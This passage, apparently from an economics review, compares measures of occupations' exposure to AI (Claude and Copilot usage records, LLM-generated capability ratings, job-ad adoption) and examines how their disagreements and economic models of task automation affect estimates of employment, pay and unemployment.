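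People's use of Claude mostly fits the ratings. E1 tasks account for 68% of it, though GPT-4 put only about one in seven tasks in that class, and E0 tasks account for just 3%. Observed exposure is also slightly correlated with official forecasts. For every 10 points of extra exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth from 2024 to 2034, whereas beta alone shows no such relationship. This is weak support for the measure because, as Massenkoff and McCrory note, past projections have added little to what existing trends already predicted.

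### Microsoft's Copilot score

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built a score from 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched each conversation to every relevant item among 332 O*NET work activities, rather than to a single task. These activities are broader than tasks, and many occupations share them.

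They also separated what the user wanted from what Copilot did. When someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while Copilot's action is to advise others on technology, as a support technician does. In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and Copilot's actions had no activity in common.

The AI applicability score adds up, over the activities in an occupation that account for at least 0.05% of Copilot use:

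w × c × s

Here *w* is the activity's importance in the occupation, *c* is the share of the activity's conversations in which Copilot completed the user's task, and *s* is the share in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity that makes up a quarter of a job, with *c* at 80% and *s* at 50%, adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.10, to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the score once for user goals and once for AI actions, then average the two.

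The scores are low because each is the product of three fractions. The highest-scoring group, media and communication workers, averages 0.38, while home health aides and nursing assistants average 0.04. Because the level of the scores depends heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, Tomlinson and colleagues advise using them to compare occupations, not as absolute measures. Another AI model, GPT-4o, did the matching. Its agreement with human annotators was about 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.51, so the categories are not clearly defined.

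The Copilot score has a correlation of 0.73 with the share of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated E1, but only 0.13 with wages. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a stronger link with pay partly because they did not weight occupations by employment. Weighting can't be the whole explanation, because average beta still rises steeply from the lowest-paid to the highest-paid fifth of workers when occupations are weighted by employment. The Copilot score also ranks jobs differently, with retail sales workers averaging 0.30, compared with 0.17 for lawyers and judges and 0.11 for top executives.

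The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the Copilot score in its own AI exposure categories. The score's data are old for that purpose because they predate today's agents. Scores rose even within the nine months the data cover, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of activities.

### Whose use the records capture

Each of these scores depends on who uses one company's product. Tomlinson and colleagues note that ChatGPT users do more writing, while Claude users do more coding and mathematics. In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic linked to their activity in 2026, about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey left out infrequent users, but those occupations account for a similar share of Claude use.

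In the same survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. If a manager has Claude write a program, that raises the score for programmers. Observed exposure excludes personal use, such as a home cook asking for a recipe, but it can't check whether the person doing a task belongs to the occupation. The 75% for programmers therefore measures how much of programmers' work people in any occupation do with Claude. That may be the right measure for judging whether employers will need fewer programmers, but it is a poor guide to how much programmers themselves use AI.

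To test how the choice of platform affects exposure scores, Mouchel and colleagues built an index from the judgments of seven AI models, then weighted the models to fit Claude use as closely as possible. The weighting lowered average exposure by about a third for the lowest-paid fifth of workers (from 0.127 to 0.086) and by 15% for the highest-paid fifth. Part of the fall is mechanical. Most tasks have no recorded use, so the fitting favoured the most cautious model. Even so, the weighting moved measured exposure towards the kinds of work that Claude's users do.

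Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had any observed exposure. Zero exposure can mean that AI doesn't help with the task, adoption is slow, the task is rare, or people use another product for it. Lawyers often rely on specialised legal services whose use neither Anthropic nor Microsoft can see. In the Copilot data, legal support workers, who include paralegals, average 0.06, the same as construction helpers. The capability index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use gives paralegals 0.86. The low Copilot figure may reflect what people typed into a free chatbot in 2024 more than it reflects paralegals' work.

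The filter in observed exposure produces a different kind of zero. A task that the 2023 ratings put in E0 scores zero however much people use Claude for it. This discards only about 3% of use, but it makes observed exposure a flawed test of those ratings, because the measure can't show that a task was wrongly put in E0.

Mouchel and colleagues measured how well the 2023 ratings predict observed exposure. Given a random task with observed exposure and a random task without it, the ratings place the first higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the tasks that pass the filter, the figure drops to 54%. E1 tasks draw most of the traffic, but an E1 task is only somewhat more likely than an E2 task to reach the minimum. The ratings separate desk work from physical work well, but are much worse at predicting which desk tasks people bring to Claude.

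### Adoption in job advertisements

None of these records shows which employers have taken up AI. Ahn and Carollo's adoption measure, built from job advertisements, comes closer. They took the share of postings in each occupation that ask for AI skills, using data from Lightcast, a company that collects online advertisements, and averaged these shares by detailed industry. An accountant at a hospital and an accountant at a software company therefore have the same exposure score but can have different adoption scores. The adoption measure also changes over time, while the exposure scores stay fixed.

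Ahn and Carollo found that their measure correlates strongly across industries with the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms directly about their use of AI. In that survey, more firms report using AI to supplement tasks than to automate them fully.

The two sources still measure different things. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its clerks has no reason to mention AI in its job advertisements, and a firm that uses AI to avoid hiring clerks may not advertise. Machine-learning skills also include older techniques, so a bank that recruits people to build fraud-detection models counts as an adopter even if its office staff never use a language model.

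## How far the scores disagree, and what that does to findings

The most widely used capability scores are based on GPT-4's ratings, and one way to test them is to have other models rate the same tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate the same O*NET tasks using the 2023 rubric. Average exposure was 0.14 with one model and 0.51 with another, and the models agreed on the labels of as few as 57% of tasks. The models are from much the same generation, so progress in AI explains little of the gap.

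Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Ratings of advertising managers and chief executives differed in a similar way. One model put 3% of occupations in the high-exposure group, and another put 51% there.

Yin and colleagues then ran the same difference-in-differences comparison with each model's scores. Among individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. Across counties, the estimate ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant, depending on the model. Differences in scale could explain some of the variation among individual workers, because if one model gives occupations a narrower range of scores, the same gap in employment implies a bigger effect per point. But a change of scale can't turn a negative estimate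 positive, so the models must disagree about which counties are more exposed.

In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the reversal as one model predicting employment losses and another predicting gains. The estimate of gains is statistically insignificant, so it is weak evidence that employment rose. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two estimates would have concluded either that exposure reduced employment or that it had no clear effect, depending on which one they saw.

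### Rankings agree better than levels

Other teams have found more agreement, at least about which jobs are more exposed than others. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. Rank correlations between the models ran from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores how well AI could learn each task by trial and error, and its occupation scores from different models had correlations of about 0.97. Fourteen models that scored Chinese job advertisements for *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) also agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.81 for any single model, where 1 is perfect.

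The form of the question probably explains part of the contrast with Yin and colleagues. The 2023 rubric requires a single label. If one model puts the probability that a chatbot can halve a task's time at 55% and another puts it at 45%, the first may give the task full credit and the second none, although their estimates are close. Henseke and colleagues instead asked for a probability for each label and used a time-saving threshold of 25%. Raising the threshold to 50% cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but hardly changed the ranking of jobs.

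Running the same model again changed the ranking little. Moving between versions of Google's models changed it about as much as switching to another company's model, so reporting only the brand of model leaves out something important. Averaging across models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for all nine.

### How many workers count as exposed

Mouchel and colleagues tried to find out which choices matter most. They had seven openly available models from six developers rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET twice, using a rubric updated for 2026. The first time, each model received only descriptions of the job and the task. The second time, it also received up to five relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with O*NET survey answers about working conditions. It had to break the task into steps and base its label on the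 steps that take most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven sets of ratings using either equal weights or the weights fitted to Claude use.

The seven models given the evidence differed from GPT-4 mainly on E2 tasks, which need software or image tools beyond a chatbot. GPT-4 rated 41% of tasks E2 in 2023, while the seven models rated between 12% and 24% of them E2. Six of the seven also rated more tasks E1 than GPT-4 did. The comparison between old and new ratings therefore depends on the weight given to E2 tasks, which is half in the beta score. The next table shows how the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 changes with that weight.

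| Credit for an E2 task | GPT-4's 2023 ratings (millions) | New ratings with evidence, equal weights (millions) | New ratings with evidence, fitted to Claude use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new ratings give a higher count of exposed workers than the old ones when E2 tasks get little or no credit, and a lower count when they get three-quarters or full credit. At the usual half credit, the result depends on how the seven models are combined. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right credit, because it is a judgment about how much weight to give now to software that nobody has built yet. That seems right for any single year, although the question gets easier to answer as firms build the tools or fail to.

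The evidence also had a large effect, cutting the number of exposed workers from 69.0 million to 39.0 million at half credit and with equal weights. The study introduced the passages, survey answers and step-by-step instructions at the same time, so it can't show which of them caused the drop.

These choices also change how steeply exposure rises with pay. The next table divides US workers into fifths by the 2021 median wage of their occupation and gives E2 tasks half weight.

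| Fifth of workers (median wage of occupation) | 2023 ratings | No evidence, equal weights | No evidence, fitted to Claude use | Evidence, equal weights | Evidence, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ($24,000–30,000) | 0.177 | 0.257 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| Second ($30,000–38,000) | 0.309 | 0.398 | 0.303 | 0.251 | 0.205 |
| Third ($38,000–49,000) | 0.332 | 0.361 | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.222 |
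| Fourth ($49,000–77,000) | 0.437 | 0.619 | 0.511 | 0.413 | 0.349 |
| Highest ($77,000–202,000) | 0.498 | 0.734 | 0.640 | 0.493 | 0.418 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

In every column, the highest-paid fifth is the most exposed and the lowest-paid fifth the least, but the ratio between them ranges from about three to about five. If a government offered retraining to everyone in an occupation scoring above 0.5, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth would qualify under the 2023 ratings and 0.5% under the ratings in the last column. The share of the highest-paid fifth who qualify would rise from 34.2% to 38.4%.

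The new ratings may not be the better guide to low-paid work. They rely mostly on English-language business and technology reporting, which covers offices much better than kitchens or warehouses, so a low score for a low-paid job may mean only that journalists have written little about AI in it. The seven models are also fairly small, which may make them cautious, and Mouchel and colleagues have no independent human check of the labels. However, all four versions of the new ratings separated physical from non-physical tasks better than GPT-4's ratings did, judged against a classification by the Microsoft researchers who built the Copilot score.

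### Errors that bias a result

Random errors in a score would be a fairly mild problem. Suppose each extra point of true exposure lowers an occupation's job growth by 0.9 percentage points, and that true exposure varies across occupations with a variance of 1. The score that researchers use equals true exposure plus a random error with a variance of 0.5. A regression of job growth on the score then gives:

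−0.9 × 1 / (1 + 0.5) = −0.6

The study understates the effect by a third but gets the direction right. Economists call this attenuation.

The errors are not random if, say, the raters tend to overrate desk jobs, since other things also affect desk jobs. Let *C* be the covariance between the error and all the other influences on job growth. The estimate becomes:

(−0.9 × 1 + C) / 1.5

If higher interest rates are also costing desk workers their jobs, *C* might be −0.6. The estimate is then −1.0, which overstates the true effect. If desk jobs are growing for some unrelated reason, *C* might be 1.2. The estimate is then +0.2, so AI would seem to create jobs even though it was destroying them. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the error is the same in every sample.

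Averaging several raters' scores doesn't necessarily help either. Henseke and colleagues point out that AI models were probably all trained on much the same public discussion of which jobs AI will affect. Averaging wouldn't remove a mistake the models share, and comparing them with one another can't reveal it.

Usage scores also disagree, because each depends on who uses one company's product. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) built ten versions of a usage score from Claude and Copilot records and put each into the same regression, using 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024. All ten estimates of the effect on employment were negative, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower using the earliest Claude data and 0.22 points lower using the latest.

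Yin and Ogut also built two versions of the score that combines usage with the 2023 ratings, one from Claude's consumer chats and one from its business traffic. Computer and mathematical occupations generate 52% of the business traffic and 32% of the consumer chats. The consumer version gave significant negative estimates, and the business version gave positive but insignificant ones. Six of the ten versions failed a test for pre-trends, so none of these numbers is a good estimate of what AI did to jobs. The comparison still shows how much the results depend on which usage records a researcher has.

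A similar test used the official forecasts of job growth to 2034, which Massenkoff and McCrory had used to support observed exposure. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with projected growth 1.50 points lower when the score came from Copilot, 1.74 points higher when it came from ChatGPT, and 1.67 points higher when it came from workers' survey reports of using AI on the job.

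Yin and Ogut propose rescaling each score to represent the workforce rather than the platform's users. This shrank the employment estimate by 93% for the combined score and by 42% for Copilot, and cut the link between observed exposure and projected growth from 0.70 points to 0.38. I would not attribute all of these reductions to removing bias, because the rescaled score seems to partly measure how many people do a job. After rescaling, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, which are all very large, and Ahn and Carollo put cashiers in their least exposed group. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that when a score consists only of conversation shares, the corrected score reflects only the size of the occupation.

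### Exposure and cognitive work

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the most cited scores largely measure how cognitive a job is. Across 773 occupations, an index of cognitive ability correlates at 0.85 with the Felten index and 0.70 with GPT-4's ratings, while the correlations for manual ability are −0.91 and −0.83. Occupations rank in nearly the same order for each of the separate AI applications behind the Felten index, with one common factor accounting for about 88% of the variation.

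More exposed occupations normally pay more, but Rai found that among occupations with the same cognitive content, the more exposed ones paid less. Some economists had reported that wages in exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, but controlling for cognitive content reduced that divergence to nearly zero.

This warning is fair, because any shock to office work after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. But language models do cognitive work, so even a perfect exposure score would be closely related to cognitive content. Controlling for cognitive content therefore removes real exposure as well as the confounding. By Rai's correlations, the control leaves about 28% of the variation in the Felten index and about half of the variation in GPT-4's ratings. Webb's patent-based score avoids this problem because its correlation with cognitive content is only 0.13. But it ranks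 wastewater treatment operators as the most exposed workers, so it is unlikely to be a better guide to the effects of language models, and Rai cautions that nobody has tested its validity here.

### The case against reusing the 2023 scores

In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) criticise policy studies for continuing to use the 2023 scores without the cautions that Eloundou and colleagues attached to them. Lund and colleagues, who work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, think the scores are a reasonable starting point but out of date, focused on the US and too dependent on lists of tasks.

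On the age of the scores, they cite an index of AI capability that has risen about 26% since GPT-4. A rise in the index is hard to convert into a change in exposure, and they concede capability is a poor guide to economic impact. The new ratings by Mouchel and colleagues are more direct evidence. In the version with evidence fitted to Claude use, market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters drop from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Across all occupations, the old and new scores have a rank correlation of 0.91. The 2023 scores are therefore still usable for sorting occupations into broad groups, but they can be badly wrong about a particular job.

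Better AI does not explain all of this movement. Paediatricians' exposure scores fell, for example, although the technology did not get worse. The raters and the rubric also changed, which is why Yin and colleagues warn against running the old rubric through a newer model. To separate the effect of better AI from these changes, the same raters would have to score both the 2023 system and the current one. Until someone does this, Yin and colleagues recommend that any study using AI-generated scores report its results using several models.

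One objection is that other countries don't classify jobs as O*NET does. A Danish study could examine only the occupations with a clean match, and a British one had to assume that its occupations were equivalent to American ones. Another objection is that task lists leave out judgment, trust and the way one task leads into another. In support, Lund and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues' finding that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix physical and mental work. The models agreed well on purely physical and purely linguistic work.

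### Findings that survive a change of score

The measures agree most on the broad ordering of jobs. In all the measures from 2020 or later that Steele and Cruz compared, exposure rises with both job complexity and salary. In all nine of Henseke and colleagues' models, high-skill occupations rank at least 31 percentile points above lower-skilled ones, and 37 points above on average. By all nine models' scores, British workers in more exposed jobs were also more likely to report using AI software. It is safe to say that knowledge workers are more exposed to language models than manual workers.

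Comparisons over time between these broad groups can also give similar results with different scores, especially when researchers use the ranking of occupations and ignore the level of the scores. In Britain, hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2% relative to less exposed ones between 2022 and the period from 2023 to early 2026. The estimate was negative with all nine models' scores and varied by only about half a percentage point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly repeat their payroll comparison with five other scores. A finding that holds across scores doesn't depend on one rater, but it may still have nothing to do with AI. The British pay gap, for example, was already narrowing before ChatGPT.

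Counts of exposed workers and precise effect sizes change with the exposure score used, and estimates for small groups are also fragile. Yin and Ogut found that the estimated effect on workers under 25 was positive with the combined Claude score and negative with the Copilot score.

Results also tend to become inconsistent when a study controls for something closely correlated with exposure. Henseke and colleagues found with all nine models that online job advertisements in Britain fell in more exposed occupations relative to others after 2022. When they controlled for how easily people can do each job from home, which has a correlation of 0.82 with exposure, seven of the models gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones. The control removed most of what the models agreed on, so the estimates depended mainly on where the models disagreed.

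## Why the same exposure can raise or lower jobs and pay

An exposure score can rank accountants above cooks, but it doesn't show whether accountants will gain or lose. Economic models allow for both. Ahn and Carollo cite a framework by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo in which new technology takes over tasks that people used to do, creates new tasks for them, and makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for the work that remains. Old jobs can also disappear faster than new ones appear.

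### How much more people buy when work gets cheaper

Suppose an invented translation market needs 1,000 hours of labour to translate 1,000 pages. AI then cuts the labour per page by 20%, to 0.8 hours, and the price of a page also falls by 20%. What happens to the hours depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity ε, sales are multiplied by 0.8 to the power −ε, so:

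new hours / old hours = 0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1 − ε)

| Price elasticity | Pages sold | Hours of labour | Change in labour demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 894 | −11% |
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,563 | 1,250 | +25% |

The same technology destroys jobs in one case and creates them in another. The arithmetic assumes that the AI is free, wages stay the same, firms pass the whole saving on to customers, and labour is their only cost. The last assumption matters a lot. If labour is half the cost of a page, the price falls by 10%. At an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 23% and labour demand falls by about 1%. The elasticity would have to exceed about 2.1 for jobs to grow.

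Most occupations account for only part of the cost of what they help produce. Halving the hours that paralegals spend on a lawsuit barely changes the client's bill, so it is unlikely to bring in many more lawsuits. The models below often assume that demand responds fairly strongly to price, which makes job growth a more likely result.

### Whether AI takes the expert tasks or the simple ones

The demand example treats all labour as alike. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, instead ask who is qualified to do the work that remains after automation. In their model, each worker must be able to do every task in the occupation that machines don't do. Experts can do the simple tasks, but people without the expertise can't do the expert ones, so the hardest remaining task keeps most people out of the occupation.

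If a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job. Employment in the occupation rises and pay falls, because the skill is no longer scarce. If the machine takes over the simple tasks, workers spend their time on the expert ones. They produce and earn more, but fewer people qualify, so employment falls.

Two clerical occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018 illustrate these cases:

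- Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Employment of bookkeepers and of accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour.
- Stock and inventory clerks lost tasks that were expert for their job, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept counting and shelving. Employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while real pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour.

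Both occupations involved a lot of routine work that computers could take over, so a score based only on routine tasks would have predicted similar results for both.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to identify lost and new tasks, and rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. In occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones, pay rose relative to other occupations and employment fell. The reverse happened where required expertise declined. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which rose in occupations that gained tasks and fell in those that lost them.

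Another possible explanation for the accounting clerks is that computers made them so productive that employers needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson's model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1, though they acknowledge that it is a plausible alternative. The data also end four years before ChatGPT. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they argue that the distinction between a job's hardest and easiest tasks matters for AI as well. Beta, the usual capability score, doesn't capture this distinction because it gives a task the same credit either way.

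### Whether exposure is spread out or concentrated

Beta also doesn't show how exposure is distributed within a job. An occupation has a beta of 0.5 if every task is E2, meaning that AI can halve the time the task takes only with added software. An occupation also has a beta of 0.5 if a chatbot can speed up half the work and do nothing for the rest.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, find that AI's effect on employment depends partly on whether it affects most of a job's tasks or only a few. In one of their examples, a customer service chatbot affects most of what a service agent does. In another, software that files expense reports affects one small task and frees workers to do more of their other work. In their model, higher average exposure lowers an employer's demand for an occupation, but concentrating that exposure in a few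 tasks partly offsets the loss.

They tested this with US data from 2010 to 2023. They used online résumés to identify employees who build AI applications and what those applications do, then matched the descriptions to the O*NET tasks of other workers at the same firm. To account for differences between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't, they used variation in how many AI graduates came from the universities where each firm usually hires. Firms whose usual universities produce more AI graduates can adopt AI more cheaply. The method depends on the assumption that those universities affect a firm's hiring in no other way.

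Over five years, an occupation with average exposure one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5% of its share of the firm's employment. Exposure that was one standard deviation more concentrated added about 7.5%. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both measures would therefore lose roughly half as much as one that was higher only on average exposure.

The total effect on employment was small, partly because firms that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people overall. Within firms, employment in occupations near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid ones, but once firm growth is included, the high-paid occupations slightly increased their share of all jobs. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2% of their employment share. Food preparation's share also fell, because restaurants adopted little AI and grew more slowly.

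These results are the best causal evidence in this section, but they mostly concern older machine learning. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to apply to generative AI. But the size of each force could be quite different, because a language model can help with many tasks in an office job at once, which is closer to the chatbot case.

### When a job is only as good as its weakest task

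A worker who hands one task to AI can do the others better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on a model by Michael Kremer in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe but can still spoil the dish.

A hypothetical analyst has eight hours to produce a report and spends two hours each on gathering data, checking it, analysing it and writing. In this example, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, two hours gives a quality of 1, and a machine can do any task at a quality of 1.

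| Tasks the machine does | Analyst's hours per remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | None | None | 1 |

The analyst is worth more to the firm when three tasks are automated than when none are. The firm can produce the original report without an analyst only when the machine can also do the last task. Job losses could therefore be small for a long time and then rise quickly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores which add up exposure task by task will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

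The example favors the analyst by assuming that quality keeps rising in proportion to time, which it rarely does, and that someone will pay for a better report. If customers are happy with the old one, the firm can have each analyst write several, and the number of analysts again depends on the price elasticity of demand. In that case, jobs could disappear long before AI covers every task.

How a job's tasks are arranged may matter too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that the steps AI carries out tend to be consecutive, and that AI does less of a job when the exposed steps are scattered. A plausible reason is that someone has to check and hand over the work at each break.

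### Winners and losers in the same occupation

The analyst and the accounting clerks are stand-ins for everyone in their occupation. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, let colleagues differ in what they are good at. When AI takes over a task, each worker spends more time on the others. The direct effect on a worker's pay from this change in the job is approximately:

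share of working time on the automated task × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task)

The average weights each task by the time it takes. Skill is measured in logarithms, so a gap of 0.5 is a difference of about 65% in productivity. Suppose two clerks each spend 20% of their time processing records, and AI takes over that task. The clerk who is 0.5 better at records than at the rest of the job loses about 10% of pay (0.2 × −0.5), while the clerk who is 0.5 worse at records gains about 10%. Anything that affects the whole occupation, such as a change in the price of its output, also affects their pay.

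Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from the wages and job changes of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018. They then assumed that language models would automate the share of each type of task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. In this model, moderate exposure raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them. People in slightly exposed jobs no longer have to do tasks they were not especially good at, while people in highly exposed jobs often chose those jobs because they were good at the tasks AI now does. Their wages fall if they stay, and their next-best occupations tend to need the same skills.

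In this projection, pay for social skills rises and pay for analytical skills falls. Low earners gain slightly more because analytical skills are more common among high earners.

Average pay in an exposed occupation can rise even when many of the people who used to work there suffer these losses. In an earlier version of the model (2025), which held the prices of what occupations produce fixed, average pay rose in the most exposed occupations because the mix of workers changed. Record specialists left and took pay cuts, and people who were good with customers moved in.

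The projection makes the strong assumptions that labour markets are competitive, everyone works, and the elasticity of demand across occupations is 2. The model reproduces the number of people in each occupation well (a correlation of 0.94), but does less well on average pay by occupation (0.49), which is the outcome it is supposed to predict.

### Easier tasks and the pay gap

Freund and Mann model AI as replacing people in some tasks. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also consider AI that makes tasks faster or easier. Making tasks easier, which they call simplification, raises the productivity of less skilled workers the most. They cite experiments in which AI helped weaker performers more than strong ones.

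In their moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, mostly because AI speeds up or takes over tasks. Inequality, measured by the 90–10 wage ratio, falls by 24%, mostly because of simplification. This ratio divides the pay of someone who earns more than 90% of workers by the pay of someone who earns more than 10%.

Simplification has much the same effect as in Autor and Thompson's example of inventory clerks. More people can do the job, so employment rises and relative pay falls. In the model, many of the occupations that grow most are also those whose relative pay falls most. Workers also have less reason to build skills, which holds back growth.

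These figures assume that everyone uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adopting it, which they estimate is highest for less skilled workers, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%, but the gain in average wages shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. The prediction of lower inequality therefore depends much less on that assumption than the prediction of higher pay does. Both predictions rely on AI models' ratings of what AI can do, which vary a lot from one model to another.

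If AI lowers inequality, the effect may not last. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) model workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. In many of their cases, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. Experiments with today's AI could therefore be a poor guide to the effects of better systems.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

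Exposure could also affect entrants and veterans in the same occupation differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge but not tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and learn from a textbook, such as the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from experience, such as knowing which clients' deadlines are firm.

Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* connects this to Autor and Thompson's model. Applying textbook knowledge is the expert part of a new graduate's job but the simple part of a veteran's. The same AI system can therefore replace the graduate and make the veteran more valuable. Later sections cover tests of this idea in payroll and wage data.

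When machines take over the expert part of a job, Autor and Thompson predict lower pay but more employment, because less qualified people can now do the job. Entrants would lose jobs only if too little of the junior role remained to be worth a salary, or if starting pay couldn't fall far enough. The simplification that Althoff and Reichardt describe would instead favor entrants, because it helps inexperienced people do work that used to require experience. The effect on entrants depends mainly on whether employers prefer to pair AI with a lower-paid novice or a higher-paid experienced worker.

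Employers may also save money now by not hiring entrants. But Davis points out that entrants learn tacit knowledge by doing the codified tasks, so firms that stop hiring them will eventually run short of experienced workers.

### The predicted signs

Most of these models predict pay and employment, not unemployment. In Freund and Mann's model, for example, everyone has a job by assumption. The unemployment column below is therefore an inference. When an occupation needs fewer people, its workers' job-finding rate should fall and their unemployment should rise, at least until they move to other work.

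| Model | Case | Pay of exposed workers | Their unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity, labour the only cost | Below 1 | Down | Up |
| | Above 1 | Up | Down |
| Autor and Thompson | AI takes the expert tasks | Down | Down, unless former experts hold out for their old pay |
| | AI takes the simple tasks | Up | Up for those who no longer qualify |
| Hampole and colleagues | Exposure across most tasks | Probably down (not measured) | Up |
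| | Exposure in a few tasks | Unclear | Smaller rise or none |
| Gans and Goldfarb | Some or most tasks automated | Can rise | Little change |
| | Every task automated | Down | Up |
| Freund and Mann | Moderate exposure | Up on average | Little change |
| | High exposure | Down on average | Up while workers change occupation |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Everyone adopts AI | Up on average, most for the low-paid | Unclear |
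| Codified and tacit knowledge | Entrants | Down | Up |
| | Veterans | Up | Little change |

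## Unemployment rates in US household surveys

American workers highly exposed to AI have long had lower unemployment than other workers, because they lose their jobs less often. Researchers therefore ask whether the gap has narrowed since late 2022. The studies below all use the Current Population Survey (CPS). Some find that the gap has narrowed, some find no clear change, and one finds that it has widened.

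### Studies that find little change

*AI and Jobs*, an analysis by Eckhardt and Goldschlag published in August 2025 by the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, using the 2021 Felten index. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The gap between the two groups widened by 0.64 points, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were pushing exposed workers out of their jobs.

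Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the CPS's repeat interviews, a year apart, to check whether displaced workers were missing from the unemployment count because they had retired or given up looking. The most exposed workers were the least likely to have left the labour force, and the share leaving had been roughly flat since 2022. The share switching to a less exposed occupation began to fall in 2019 and was still well below its 2018 level.

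The result depends partly on the AI exposure score. Eckhardt and Goldschlag tried five scores and compared the most exposed workers with everyone else, before and after the start of 2024. Unemployment rose by about 0.2 percentage points more among the most exposed workers when they used GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and by about 0.3 points more when they used a similar score based on an earlier OpenAI model. They consider these differences quite small, and they found no clear difference with the other three scores.

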